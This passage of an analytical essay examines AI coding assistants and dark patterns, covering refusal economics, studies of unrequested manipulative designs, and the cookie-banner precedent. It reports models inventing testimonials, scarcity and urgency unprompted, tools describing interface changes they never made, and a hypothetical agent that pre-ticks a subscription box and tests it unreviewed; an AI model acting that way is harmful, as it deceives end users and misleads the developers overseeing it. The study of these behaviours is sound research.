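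Novices still have substitutes. A shop owner on Shopify can install a countdown plugin without seeing any code. But someone who has built a site by talking to one assistant may not know that such plugins exist or think to look for them. If the site runs on an AI website builder, a plugin for another platform won't work, and switching means rebuilding the site. So the claim that developers can easily go elsewhere is strong for professionals but much less certain for novices.

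### Do small obstacles stop developers?

Dark patterns work because small obstacles change behaviour, so it is odd to claim that a refusal is too small an obstacle to matter. If a few extra screens can stop people from declining an offer they don't want, a refusal might stop some developers from building those screens.

The comparison has limits. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, about two-thirds of the people who would normally have declined still did, even when faced with aggressive dark patterns. A developer who expects a page to bring in tens of thousands of dollars will also put up with far more inconvenience than a subscriber trying to save $43. The developer can choose among several assistants and any number of plugins, while the subscriber has only one cancellation page to use.

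A refusal may do more, though, than an ordinary obstacle such as a confusing button, because it alerts the developer that something is wrong. A developer who copied a false countdown from a competitor may not have realised that it can be illegal. An employee whose manager asked for the countdown can use the refusal to argue against building it. But a refusal won't do much to deter a developer who has already decided to deceive people.

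Nobody seems to have tracked what developers do after an assistant refuses, so the evidence is indirect. The popularity of ready-made plugins suggests that effort matters to some developers. Research on fraud is also relevant. Squire argues that the cost of paying people to talk to victims has traditionally limited online scams, and found that AI models could play both scammer and victim for about 2.5 cents per successful payment. If effort held scams back, removing it should lead to more of them. But the experiment measured what the models would do, not how many scammers would use them. The comparison with dark patterns is also limited, because an advance-fee scam needs a new conversation for every victim, while a developer needs the code for a dark pattern only once.

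It seems reasonable to expect a refusal to stop some half-hearted developers and almost no determined ones. How many are half-hearted is unknown.

### One request, two developers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a professional and a novice each ask an assistant for a sign-up page with mild dark patterns. The professional's page would get 10,000 visitors and the novice's 1,000. At the rate estimated earlier, the harm H if the page goes online is $62,000 for the professional's page and $6,200 for the novice's.

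| | Professional | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of deployment if the assistant helps | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of deployment if it refuses | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Harm if deployed | $62,000 | $6,200 |
| Expected harm prevented by refusing | $620 | $1,240 |

The novice's starting probability is lower because the novice is less likely to finish the site at all. The refusal is 20 times as likely to stop the novice's dark pattern as the professional's, but it prevents only twice as much harm because the novice's site is much smaller. An assistant therefore could not prevent the most harm simply by concentrating on beginners.

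The novice's result is also sensitive to the assumptions. If the novice knows about a suitable plugin, the probability after a refusal might be 0.59 instead of 0.40, and the harm prevented falls to $62. If the plugin also generates fake orders and does 50% more harm than the page the novice first asked for, refusing raises the expected harm by about $1,770, from 0.60 × $6,200 = $3,720 if the assistant helps to 0.59 × $9,300 = $5,487 if it refuses.

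According to the triviality argument, the assistant should help because refusing prevents almost no harm. The professional's result shows a weakness in this argument, because even a tiny chance of preventing harm can outweigh the inconvenience of a refusal when the possible harm is thousands of times larger. Suppose the refusal takes ten minutes of the professional's time, worth $15. The page would do $62,000 of harm if deployed, so refusing would break even if it lowered the probability of deployment by only 0.00024, or if about one such refusal in 4,000 stopped the page for good.

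That calculation covers only requests that are for dark patterns. When an assistant cannot tell whether a request is for one, it also has to count the legitimate developers it turns away. A rule against all countdown timers would have covered 157 deceptive timers in the shops that Mathur and colleagues studied, along with 236 that they had not found to be deceptive.

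## How often do coding assistants add dark patterns nobody asked for?

The professional and the novice in the last example both wanted a dark pattern. Many developers only want a page that works or sells more, and the assistant adds a dark pattern anyway. Two research teams measured how often this happens and both found it common, though their rates depend heavily on what they counted. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

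### A shoe shop built with ChatGPT

Krauß and colleagues recruited people with some programming knowledge and gave them a fictional job at a small company that sells sneakers. The company stocks famous brands and also makes its own shoe, "The Schu". Half of the participants built a product page, and the other half built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. All of them used the free version of ChatGPT and worked through three tasks:

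1. Get ChatGPT to write the page.
2. Get it to change the page so that more customers choose The Schu, or sign up for the newsletter.
3. Ask for a further increase.

Participants had to write prompts in their own words and could not edit the code by hand. The researchers wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions, so they kept only sessions in which every prompt was neutral. A neutral prompt contained no design objects (such as a button or a colour), no design operations (such as "enlarge" or "highlight"), and no words like "force" or "prevent". After removing incomplete sessions and those that broke the rules, they had 20 of the original 50.

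Of the 20 first versions, 14 had no dark patterns. The other six had fairly mild ones, such as listing The Schu first on the page. By the third version, all 20 pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Product pages averaged six and checkouts three. The first version of one product page had a banner that moved up and down to catch the eye. Two requests later, the page also had invented testimonials, low-stock messages, a limited-time offer and a table that compared The Schu with its rivals using made-up data.

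ChatGPT often explained what these additions were for. In one reply, it described using "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". It could describe how a dark pattern works, and it connected this with an ordinary request for more sales, but it almost never presented this as a problem. Only one participant received anything like a warning, which said that a pre-ticked newsletter box needs careful handling "to avoid negative reactions", a concern more about the shop's reputation than about its customers. Three others got faint hints, such as a suggestion to replace an invented review with real customer feedback if there was any, and the remaining 16 got neither a warning nor a hint.

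Most participants saw nothing wrong either. Seventeen of the 20 were satisfied or very satisfied with their page. When the researchers asked directly about its morality, nine rated it positively, five neutrally and six negatively. Only four raised a specific concern: two objected to fake reviews or ratings, one to newsletter offers that were hard to decline, and one to needless urgency. This may be partly because 15 rated their own knowledge of dark patterns as "novice" or "advanced beginner". They also knew the shop was fictional, and might have examined a page for real customers more closely.

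The prompts were neutral about design but asked for a particular result. One participant, for example, asked ChatGPT to make people "more tempted to sign up". ChatGPT couldn't lower the company's prices or make a better shoe, so when it was asked a second time for more sales, it could change little except how the page persuades people. It could still have done this honestly, for example by describing the shoe more clearly. The researchers compared only the first and third versions, so they can't separate the effect of the sales goal from the effect of asking repeatedly.

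To see whether other models behave the same way, the researchers gave the prompts from five of the sessions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's final pages had two to six dark patterns, and Gemini's had zero to two. Gemini sometimes described changes without making them, which kept its count down. In one session, Claude built several aggressive newsletter prompts and then advised the developer to consider whether using them was legal and ethical. This was the only such explicit warning from any of the three models.

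### Larger tests without participants

In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) sent standard requests directly to four models. Each was one plain sentence, such as a request for a widget that lets people cancel a membership. Of the 312 page components they collected, such as search bars and shopping carts, 37% contained at least one dark pattern. The team then expanded the work into *Deception at Scale*, which used newer models and 1,296 components in two studies.

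Study 1 accounts for 1,080 of those components. Four models each produced 15 types of component six times under each of three instructions. The baseline instruction included no goal. The user-interest instruction asked for good usability, and the business-interest instruction included goals such as larger orders and more returning visitors. Annotators found at least one dark pattern in 603 components, or 55.8%.

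| Model or instruction | Components with a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% |
| User interest | 46.7% |
| Baseline | 52.5% |
| Business interest | 68.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 differed significantly from the two models with the highest rates, and no other differences between models were statistically significant. The business-interest instruction raised the rate significantly above the baseline. The user-interest instruction lowered it by a smaller amount that could be due to chance.

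The type of component mattered far more than the model:

| Component | With a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| Sale banner | 100% |
| Membership sign-up | 95.8% |
| Membership cancellation | 81.9% |
| Account creation | 81.9% |
| Account sign-in | 76.4% |
| Single product | 72.2% |
| Featured products | 69.4% |
| Ratings | 62.5% |
| Product list | 61.1% |
| Shopping cart | 51.4% |
| Navigation | 29.2% |
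| Shipping | 22.2% |
| Filter | 20.8% |
| Order tracking | 6.9% |
| Search | 5.6% |

Dark patterns were most common where a business has the most to gain from a customer's decision. Businesses profit little from misleading search bars, and the sites in the models' training data probably contain few of them.

More than half of the baseline components had a dark pattern even though the instruction didn't mention sales. This answers the objection that the shoe-shop study hinted at dark patterns by asking for more sales. But Chen and colleagues told the models to imitate a real shop and not to use placeholder text. To follow those instructions without facts about the shop, a model has to invent the discount, the deadline and the happy customer. A developer who asks for a template might get fewer invented claims.

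The two teams' results also don't fit together well. Six of the 20 first versions of the shoe shop (30%) had a dark pattern. That rate ought to be higher than the 52.5% for single components, because a whole page has more places for a dark pattern. The teams tested different models, but they probably also counted different things as dark patterns.

### What the annotators counted

In Study 1, the annotators recorded 1,061 dark patterns. Of these, 226 concerned colour, typically a bright button for the action the shop wants. A bright "Keep membership" button beside a pale "Cancel" link can steer people, but a bright "Add to cart" button on a product page is much harder to object to, since most visitors to that page are shopping.

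Another 114 concerned missing information, such as a newsletter form with no privacy notice. The omission matters if the form goes online as is, but the models were producing isolated components, and a finished site might have the notice in its footer or on the next screen. *Hidden Darkness* had a similar problem with pop-ups, where 41 of its 44 "restrictive" designs got that label because they had no close button. Its annotators applied a separate label, for designs that create false beliefs, to only five of the 312 components.

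Chen and colleagues asked each model to explain its design choices, and many of the labels in *Deception at Scale* rest on those explanations. If a model wrote that a bright colour would encourage a "beneficial action", the annotators counted that towards a dark pattern, although an end user would see only the button. The team argues that explanations reveal intentions that a screenshot hides. This is plausible for a pop-up that opens when someone tries to leave, because a static picture cannot show that behaviour.

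However, these explanations are not very reliable. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with results in 120 interfaces from five tools, including ChatGPT and Claude. The tools had not carried out about a quarter of what they described overall, and 34% of what they said about how the interface works. The study did not look for dark patterns, but it suggests that some of the tricks a model describes may be missing from the interface it builds.

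The use of explanations may also be part of the reason the rate rose from 37% in the first audit to 55.8% in the second. The team changed the models, the components and the list of dark patterns between the audits, so the increase does not show that newer models are worse.

The annotators disagreed widely at first and settled many cases by discussion. By Study 2 they were fairly consistent, with an average agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. That score shows that they applied the same rules, but not whether a design feature such as a bright button harms anyone.

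### The rate under a stricter reading

The published totals allow a rough recalculation. They don't show exactly which labels fell on which components, so the results are limits and not exact rates:

- **Without colour:** removing 226 labels can clear at most 226 components. That leaves at least 603 − 226 = 377, or 34.9% of the 1,080.
- **Without colour or missing information:** this removes 340 labels. Only 273 components had a single label, so the other 67 removals could clear at most 33 components with two labels each. At least 603 − 273 − 33 = 297 components remain, or 27.5%.
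- **Without any interface interference:** at most 36.1% of components still have a dark pattern.

The last of these is probably too strict, because interface interference also includes preselected extras, which cost people money. Study 1 suggests that somewhere between a quarter and a half of the components had a dark pattern most people would recognise. That is well below the sale banner's 100%, but still a lot given that nobody asked for dark patterns.

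The shoe-shop numbers also fall under a stricter definition. Krauß and colleagues found 101 dark patterns in the 20 final pages, but 30 of them belong to four categories that the team added itself and calls arguable. The largest is the "(fake) discount", with 18 cases. Without these categories, the average falls from about five per page to 3.6. Leaving out visually prominent elements as well reduces it to 2.7. At least one page had only a single dark pattern, so the finding that all 20 pages contained dark patterns might not hold under a stricter count.

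The remaining patterns in the shoe shop are more serious, though. They include 11 sets of testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and seven low-stock messages. ChatGPT made these up, since it knew nothing about the company's customers or stock. An honest developer would replace them with facts before the site opened, but a developer in a hurry might leave them in, and a new shop would have no real testimonials to use instead.

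The harm also depends on how well each dark pattern works. People in the browser experiment by Guo and colleagues resisted prominent buttons far better than hidden information, so prominent buttons, the dark pattern that models add most often, may be among the least effective. Obstruction and sneaking, which can be much harder to escape, were rare in Study 1, with 37 and 38 recorded cases. A count that treats a bright button and a hidden fee as equal is therefore a poor measure of how much money end users would lose.

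Lin's planned audit would deal with this by scoring severity. A guilt-tripping link would score one point, terms hidden in faint text three, and an item added to the basket without the shopper's consent five. The weights are a matter of judgement, but a tool that mostly produces bright buttons would no longer look as bad as one that adds hidden charges.

### Are assistants worse than human designers?

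The 55.8% measures something different from the 11.1% of shopping sites on which Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns in 2019, so the gap doesn't show that AI has made things five times worse. Mathur's team counted whole websites and relied on text, while Chen's team examined single components by eye and took colours into account.

Chen and colleagues make a more careful comparison with the same 2019 data, but they compare the share of each collection's dark patterns that belongs to each strategy. Interface interference and forced action make up a larger share of the models' dark patterns than of people's, and social engineering makes up a smaller share.

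Shares can mislead when one team counts something the other cannot see. Suppose a collection has 40 urgency messages and 10 oversized buttons, so social engineering makes up 80% of it. If someone rechecks the same pages and adds 50 labels for bright colours, its share drops to 40%, although every urgency message is still there. This could explain some of the difference between models and people.

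A fair test would give the same brief to models and human designers and have annotators judge the results without knowing who made them. Neither team did this, so there is no good evidence on whether a developer would get fewer dark patterns from a person. The studies show, however, that an assistant can add dark patterns the developer didn't ask for.

### Can a different instruction reduce them?

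In Study 2 the team looked for an instruction that would work better than general advice on usability. They chose six types of component with high, middling and low rates, and the models with the highest and lowest rates in Study 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They tried three new instructions:

- a single sentence telling the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design
- six rules that describe dark patterns, such as not making a task harder than it needs to be
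- twelve rules based on human values, such as protecting people's economic interests, privacy and informed consent.

The new instructions produced 216 components, which the team compared with the matching components from Study 1. There were 72 components for each instruction. The last two columns show how often a strategy appeared.

| Instruction | With a dark pattern | Interface interference | Social engineering |
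|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.2% | 43 | 11 |
| Usability | 56.9% | 48 | 10 |
| One sentence | 48.6% | 37 | 11 |
| Six rules | 45.8% | 24 | 12 |
| Human values | 38.9% | 26 | 11 |

The human-values instruction had the lowest rate, 15.3 percentage points below the baseline. But the differences among the five instructions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so chance could account for them. Even if the instruction really lowered the rate from 54% to 39%, a direct comparison of two groups this small (72 each) would detect the drop slightly less than half the time, so the study leaves open whether the instruction works.

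The entire drop came from Gemini, whose count of components with dark patterns fell from 22 of 36 to 11 with the human-values instruction. DeepSeek's count stayed at 17. If the effect is real, an instruction that works on one model may do nothing for another, so a company would have to test it on the model it uses.

Social engineering hardly changed under any instruction. The models used fewer attention-grabbing elements, partly because a rule about helping people feel calm led them to choose neutral colours. So the instructions seem to have worked best on the most disputed dark patterns. The numbers are too small to be sure, but a company that reported only the overall rate could miss this difference.

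The usability instruction did slightly worse than no instruction in this sample. Chen and colleagues point out that good usability and manipulation can look alike. A rule requiring high visibility can produce a clear menu or a sale banner in glaring colours.

### Nobody has tested current models

No published audit appears to have measured unrequested dark patterns in code from current models, or from coding agents that build and deploy a whole site. Lin plans to test the coding agent Cursor and the design tools v0 and Framer AI. Researchers have examined AI-built software for other faults. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) covers programs that people made by describing what they wanted to an AI, and reports at least one security vulnerability in 91.0% of those that were online. Nobody seems to have checked a similar collection for dark patterns.

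The rate could have risen or fallen since the two studies. Newer models may follow a developer's intentions more closely and add fewer things they weren't asked for. But Chen and colleagues suspect that models built for complex reasoning are better at devising deception, because the two reasoning models in Study 1 had the highest rates. That is weak evidence, since neither model's rate differed significantly from GPT-4.1's.

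Full agents can also add dark patterns that these tests could not have found. *Deception at Scale* tested single-screen components written only in HTML and CSS, which control a page's content and appearance. A timer that restarts when the customer reloads the page needs a script, and a cancellation process so long that people give up needs several screens.

### Why refusal doesn't help here

Nobody in these studies asked for a dark pattern, so the triviality argument does not apply, and the assistant had nothing to refuse. Every sale banner in Study 1 had a dark pattern, but an assistant that refused to make sale banners would turn away every shop with a real sale. If the assistant can recognise the dark pattern, it can leave it out and deliver the rest of the page. An AI company can change what the assistant does by default through training or through standing instructions like those in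 Study 2.

A version of the uplift formula covers this case. The comparison is now between two defaults, both of which give the developer a working page:

U_default = (P_dark − P_plain) × H

P_dark is the probability that a dark pattern reaches end users under the present default, and P_plain is the same probability under a better one. Suppose 1,000 developers ask for a sign-up form, the assistant adds a dark pattern to 540 of them, and 80% of those go online unchanged, which makes 432 websites. If a new instruction cuts the 540 to 390, about the improvement seen in Study 2, the number online falls to 312. The better default therefore keeps dark patterns off 120 websites, compared with ten in the earlier example of refusing 1,000 explicit requests. H would often be smaller here, because the dark pattern on many of the 120 would only have been a bright button.

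The 80% is a guess, but the shoe-shop study suggests that many developers would not remove a dark pattern themselves. Most participants liked their pages, and few saw a moral problem even when asked to look for one.

A better default would not stop all of these developers. Some would find that the plain page sells too little and ask for more, as the participants did in their third task. If the assistant suggests only honest improvements, a few will eventually ask for a countdown by name. The triviality argument applies to those few again, because by then they want the dark pattern.

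## Do an assistant's defaults shape what the industry builds?

A better default changes the pages of the developers who receive it. Some people claim a wider effect, in which an assistant's choices gradually change what the whole industry considers a normal page. That claim has five steps:

1. Many developers use a small number of models.
2. They accept much of what the model first offers.
3. The same designs therefore appear on many sites.
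4. Designers come to see those designs as normal.
5. New models learn from those sites and repeat the designs.

If an assistant's default puts the same dark pattern on many sites, it harms those sites' users whether or not designers consider the pattern normal. If designers also get used to the pattern and new models learn it, the harm could continue after the original model is retired.

### A few tools with similar habits

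By early 2026, Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions, reported roughly eight million users and about 200,000 projects built or updated every day (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, *One Tool, One Taste?*, 2026). A change to the sign-up form it produces by default could reach a great many sites within weeks.

Developers are not tied to one tool, though. Nearly three-quarters of the coding-agent users in the survey described earlier used at least three. But switching makes less difference if the models have the same defaults. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models from six companies to write the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For a database project, every model used the same library, SQLAlchemy, in 99% or 100% of its answers. They agreed less on a deep-learning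 project, where GPT-4o-mini nearly always chose TensorFlow and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose PyTorch. These models are now old, and a popular library is often a sensible choice.

Models can share dark patterns in the same way. All four models that Chen and colleagues tested put a dark pattern in every sale banner, so a developer who switched between them would still have got one.

### Do developers keep what they are given?

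Boussioux and colleagues studied graduate students who built promotional websites for real businesses as graded coursework. The assignment recommended Lovable but allowed any AI tool. Nine students recorded themselves thinking aloud as they worked. Their recordings contain 440 spoken judgements of the results, typically quick ones such as "good", "cool" or "cute". Only 3.4% concerned originality, although the marking scheme explicitly rewarded it. Students also often left in faults they had noticed and mentioned. These figures are provisional because an AI model did the first analysis of the recordings and the researchers had not finished checking it.

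If people rarely check for a quality they're graded on, they seem even less likely to check whether a newsletter box is ticked by default.

In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that people without technical training may keep the design an AI tool gives them because they settle on the first plausible one, lose confidence when their changes go wrong, or find the code too complicated to alter. The researchers reviewed 63 papers, blog posts and forum discussions about building websites with AI, and tried six tools themselves. They didn't measure how often this happens.

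### Do AI-built sites look alike?

Each student worked for a different business, and their 73 sites covered 31 kinds of business, including taco trucks, a dry cleaner and a veterinary clinic. Boussioux and colleagues compared the homepages using image-analysis software, which sorted 64 of them (88%) into six visual types. The most common type, a wide banner above a grid of identical cards, accounted for 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card-rewards app. Half of all sites used the same typeface, Inter.

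The number six is somewhat arbitrary, since other settings of the software gave from three to twelve types. The study also had no comparison group. The students had attended the same lectures and seen the same examples, and small-business websites tend to resemble each other however people make them. So the results show that the sites were similar, but not how much of the similarity came from AI.

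Websites were becoming more alike before AI could build them. Boussioux and colleagues cite research by Goree and colleagues, who found that similarity increased after 2007 and attributed part of the trend to shared code libraries. Shin and colleagues make the same point about Bootstrap and Tailwind CSS, two popular toolkits for styling web pages. This history makes it plausible that shared tools, including AI models, lead to similar sites.

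Boussioux and colleagues did not look for dark patterns, and a card grid is harmless. But if an assistant gives a barber and an IT firm the same layout, it could also give them the same pre-ticked box.

### Does a common design become a normal one?

There is much less evidence that designers' standards change. Most of the people who built the shoe shop for Krauß and colleagues saw nothing wrong with pages full of invented urgency. But the researchers asked them only once, and most knew little about dark patterns, so they may have felt the same way before they used ChatGPT. A proper test would be to question the same designers before and after months of work with an assistant. Lin proposes to follow designers over time, but mainly to find out whether quick results discourage them from testing their designs carefully.

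Lin also describes a feedback loop in which models learn deceptive designs from the web and reproduce them in new sites. If those sites become training data, the next models will learn from even more deceptive designs. Twist and colleagues warn of a similar cycle for code libraries. Both are predictions, not measurements. An AI company that notices the problem can interrupt the cycle by changing its training data or correcting the model's behavior in later training.

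### The cookie-banner precedent

Cookie banners provide a longer record of what happens when a few suppliers set the defaults for thousands of sites. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, tightened the rules on consent to online tracking. Many site owners responded by getting a ready-made banner from a specialist supplier. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of European websites and found that three suppliers accounted for roughly 60% of the sites that used such a banner in 2024.

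Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK and collected 680 consent banners from five leading suppliers. They tested the banners against three minimum conditions based on EU law: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 80 of these early banners, or 11.8%, met all three.

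| Supplier | Sites | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantcast | 279 | 73 |
| OneTrust | 165 | 3 |
| Cookiebot | 85 | 2 |
| Crownpeak | 83 | 0 |
| TrustArc | 68 | 2 |

Quantcast supplied 73 of the 80 banners that passed. None of its banners treated scrolling or browsing as consent, while 118 of OneTrust's 165 relied on some form of implied consent. Banners therefore varied widely by supplier. But four of the five suppliers had some customers whose banners passed, so owners who wanted a better banner could get one. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether owners or suppliers were responsible for the banners that failed.

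The researchers also showed banners to 40 people during their ordinary browsing. About 93% of interactions stopped at the first page of the banner, so whoever decides whether that page has a reject button has considerable influence.

In 2021, Toth, Bielova and Roca installed ten cookie-banner services from five suppliers on empty test sites to see what a site owner would get without changing any settings (*On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, 2022). Six made "Accept" stand out more than "Reject", and a seventh showed no reject button at first. The suppliers put pressure on site owners as well as on visitors. Quantcast's standard banner asked for consent on behalf of 751 companies, and the owner had to remove any unwanted ones by hand. Another tool, a supplier's site scanner, rated an empty site "High Risk" because it had no cookie banner, though the site had no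 cookies.

### What happened when the defaults changed?

OneTrust's standard settings originally had no reject option on the first page of the banner, according to instructions for site owners from the privacy campaign group noyb. In May 2021, noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, nearly all of them OneTrust customers. noyb (2021) reported that the companies fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days, but that 82% of the companies still did not fully comply.

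OneTrust then alerted its customers and changed its standard settings, according to noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*. OneTrust maintained that its product had no problem. noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022) describes a second check of 1,631 OneTrust sites in October 2022. In March 2021, 82% of them had no button to reject all cookies, and 574 had since added one. Among the 1,148 sites that had never received a draft complaint, 543 had improved their banners. noyb credits both the new defaults and the fear of further complaints.

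If the new defaults were the main cause, sites that used a supplier should have improved more than sites that made their own banners. Dimova and colleagues compared the two using archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share with both an accept and a reject button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The trend was similar whether or not a site used a supplier. The researchers conclude that site owners made most of the improvements themselves, in response to legal pressure, and that suppliers contributed little.

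In France, for example, the data protection authority CNIL penalised Google and Meta at the end of 2021 for making cookies harder to reject than to accept. By March 2022, 16% more French sites complied, and a further 22% did so by September. One of the study's co-authors works for CNIL, which has an interest in the finding that regulators matter.

The study may also understate suppliers' influence. Dimova and colleagues reasoned that if suppliers were driving the change, nearly all their customers would have a reject button. That is a high bar, because a default can have an effect without reaching everyone, and owners can keep settings they chose years ago. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's had a reject button, compared with 27% of the banners that site owners made themselves and 13% of those from a tool called Cookies Consent. Part of this gap may exist because owners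 who care about privacy choose Cookiebot.

Rules about a specific design seem to work quickly. According to *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), most sites comply soon after a ruling declares a banner design unlawful, and fewer than 2% of banners had preselected options in 2024. But some companies found other methods. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that many sites made it hard to withdraw consent, and that opting out often failed to stop the tracking.

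A cookie banner supplier can update its banners after they go online, but a coding assistant has no control over a page once the developer has published it, so a better default affects only new pages. The law also already required these banners to offer a fair choice, whereas many of the dark patterns that assistants add, such as an overly bright button, are probably legal.

### Can sales targets undo a good default?

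A company that cares only about sales may replace whatever the assistant gives it. Chen and colleagues cite research describing dark patterns as almost inevitable when a company judges design purely by business results. Designers who object often lack the influence to stop them.

A/B testing, which compares page versions on live visitors, adds to the pressure to use dark patterns. Judging by Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, a plain sign-up page will probably lose to one with mild dark patterns. Which version the assistant wrote first doesn't affect the result.

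This is a strong objection for large companies, but small sites rarely have enough visitors for a reliable test, so they are more likely to keep the page they started with. A test is also limited to the versions someone has written, and an assistant may write them. If the assistant suggests five honest versions, the most persuasive of those will win, unless somebody at the company thinks of adding a countdown.

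Companies don't always choose the design that sells the most. Hundreds of the sites in the archive study added a reject button to their cookie banners, even though fewer visitors then give the consent that sites need for targeted advertising. Their owners probably feared a fine or bad publicity. A good default is therefore more likely to last when the law supports it.

### Would customers move to another provider?

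An AI company that acts alone may lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. This risk is greater for refusals than for defaults, because a developer always notices a refusal. A developer who asked for a newsletter form and got an unticked box has little reason to switch assistants, unless they notice that few people sign up.

In the cookie-banner market, the suppliers whose banners were more likely to include a reject button gained customers. Dimova and colleagues found that Cookies Consent, whose banners rarely had one in 2024, fell from 53% of sites that used a supplier in 2018 to 6% in 2024. Over the same period, Cookiebot grew from 10% to 24% and OneTrust from 1% to 20%. Customers may have chosen these two companies for other services, such as website scanning, rather than for their banners. Site owners who feared a fine also had a reason to pay for a more elaborate product, a pressure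 that developers choosing a coding assistant may not feel.

Even if nobody switches assistants, one company's default may have little effect on what designers regard as normal. Suppose an assistant writes a fifth of all new sign-up forms, and a better default cuts the share of its forms with dark patterns from 54% to 39%. The share among all new forms then falls by three percentage points, from 54% to 51% if the other assistants start at the same rate. This would protect many end users, but a designer looking at competitors' sites would hardly notice the change. Several large providers would probably have to change their defaults to shift what designers regard as normal.

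### Who should decide what is normal?

If a few companies can shape most new websites, it is reasonable to ask what gives them the right. Developers and end users did not choose them for that role, and their idea of good design may not suit everyone. When Shin and colleagues tried models on a landing page for a Japanese retail chain, the models produced a minimalist layout and described it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design often favours pages dense with information. An assistant that mistook a crowded page for a manipulative one would impose a foreign standard in the same way.

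An AI coding assistant's defaults can also benefit the company behind the model. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as data storage or messaging, and left the choice of service open. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to such services, and three came from companies without them. Six of the ten chose services linked to their own maker significantly more often than the three independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The difference reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents and built a whole set of files. The tasks did not involve dark patterns, but a provider that earned a commission on its customers' sales would have a reason to prefer pages that sell more.

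Deferring to public authorities does not settle the question either, because they sometimes disagree. Some European regulators want "accept" and "reject" on the same page of a cookie banner. Dimova and colleagues note that Italy's regulator has said a visitor's first action on a site may be to give consent but never to refuse it.

These are good reasons to watch what AI companies do, but the companies can't avoid having defaults. When a developer asks for a newsletter form without specifying how the signup checkbox should start, it has to start either ticked or unticked. If a company ignores the question, the default comes from the training data, and so from the habits of existing shops, which end users did not choose either.

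A company can make its defaults more legitimate by basing them on consumer law where the law is clear, publishing them, and letting outsiders test them. It can also leave some decisions to the developer. Shin and colleagues suggest that a tool asked to build a website for a São Paulo café should first show the owner several local styles, instead of assuming the look of a Western coffee shop. An assistant could likewise ask the developer about the newsletter box, although end users would still have no say.

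Legitimacy is a more serious question for refusals than for defaults. A developer who dislikes a default can change it by adding one sentence to the prompt, but a refusal is meant to stop them from getting what they asked for.

### Better defaults and refusals are separate claims

Arguments about industry norms often combine the claim that good defaults reduce unrequested dark patterns with the claim that refusing explicit requests changes what professionals consider acceptable.

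The instructions that Chen and colleagues tested provide some direct evidence for the claim about defaults, though only the increase under business goals was statistically clear. The student recordings and the shoe-shop study suggest that many people would keep the better version. The evidence does not include a study that changes an assistant's default and then checks the websites developers put online.

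None of this research tests whether refusals change professional norms. The closest comparison is probably the draft complaints sent to companies about their cookie banners, with instructions for fixing them. Companies fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days in the first round, but only 24% within 60 days in the last, when mostly reluctant companies were left. The drafts also carried the threat of a formal complaint. A coding assistant can explain its objection just as clearly, but it can't penalise a developer who ignores it.

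It is uncertain how well explanations work without penalties. Dimova and colleagues found that reject buttons were more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance on cookie banners (a correlation of 0.62). But when the French regulator, CNIL, issued a recommendation in January 2020, it produced no increase like the one that followed CNIL's action against Google and Meta. A regulator's guidance is also public and implies that fines may follow, while an assistant's refusal reaches one developer privately. If every major assistant gave the same explanation to thousands of developers, some developers might come to see fake countdowns as unprofessional. That is speculation for now, so the case for refusing to write a dark pattern has to rest mainly on whether the refusal prevents that particular page from being built.

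## What changes when coding agents build interfaces that no person reviews?

A developer who wants a dark pattern can still add it after an assistant declines to write it. That option matters less when a coding agent builds a whole site and the developer checks only that it works, because the developer may never have thought of the dark pattern.

### One shop, from instruction to launch

Suppose the owner of a small coffee business tells an agent to build an online shop and get more people to subscribe to a monthly delivery. The agent has access to the website, the payment account and the visitor statistics. It works in five stages, and at each one somebody could once have noticed a problem:

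1. The agent plans the site. It divides the job into pages and picks a measure of success, such as sign-ups per 100 visitors. A designer discussing the plan with the owner might have asked whether someone who subscribes by accident should count.
2. It writes the pages. At the checkout it ticks the box for monthly delivery in advance, as many shops do. A programmer who typed that line would at least have known it was there.
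3. It checks its work by filling in the forms and confirming that payments go through. The ticked box works, so it passes. A colleague reading the code might have asked why it was ticked.
4. It writes several versions of the sign-up page, shows them to different visitors and keeps the one that sells the most subscriptions. An analyst who saw sign-ups double overnight might have looked for the reason.
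5. It puts the winning page online and starts another round. A manager or lawyer might have had to approve the launch.

The owner gets a message that subscriptions are up. The first person to notice the box may be a customer reading a card statement.

Any of those people might not have objected, or might have objected without success. At Amazon, for example, somebody presumably proposed the changes to Prime that, according to the FTC, leadership slowed or rejected.

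The example also assumes that the owner lets the agent test and publish pages without approval, and nobody seems to have counted how many owners allow this.

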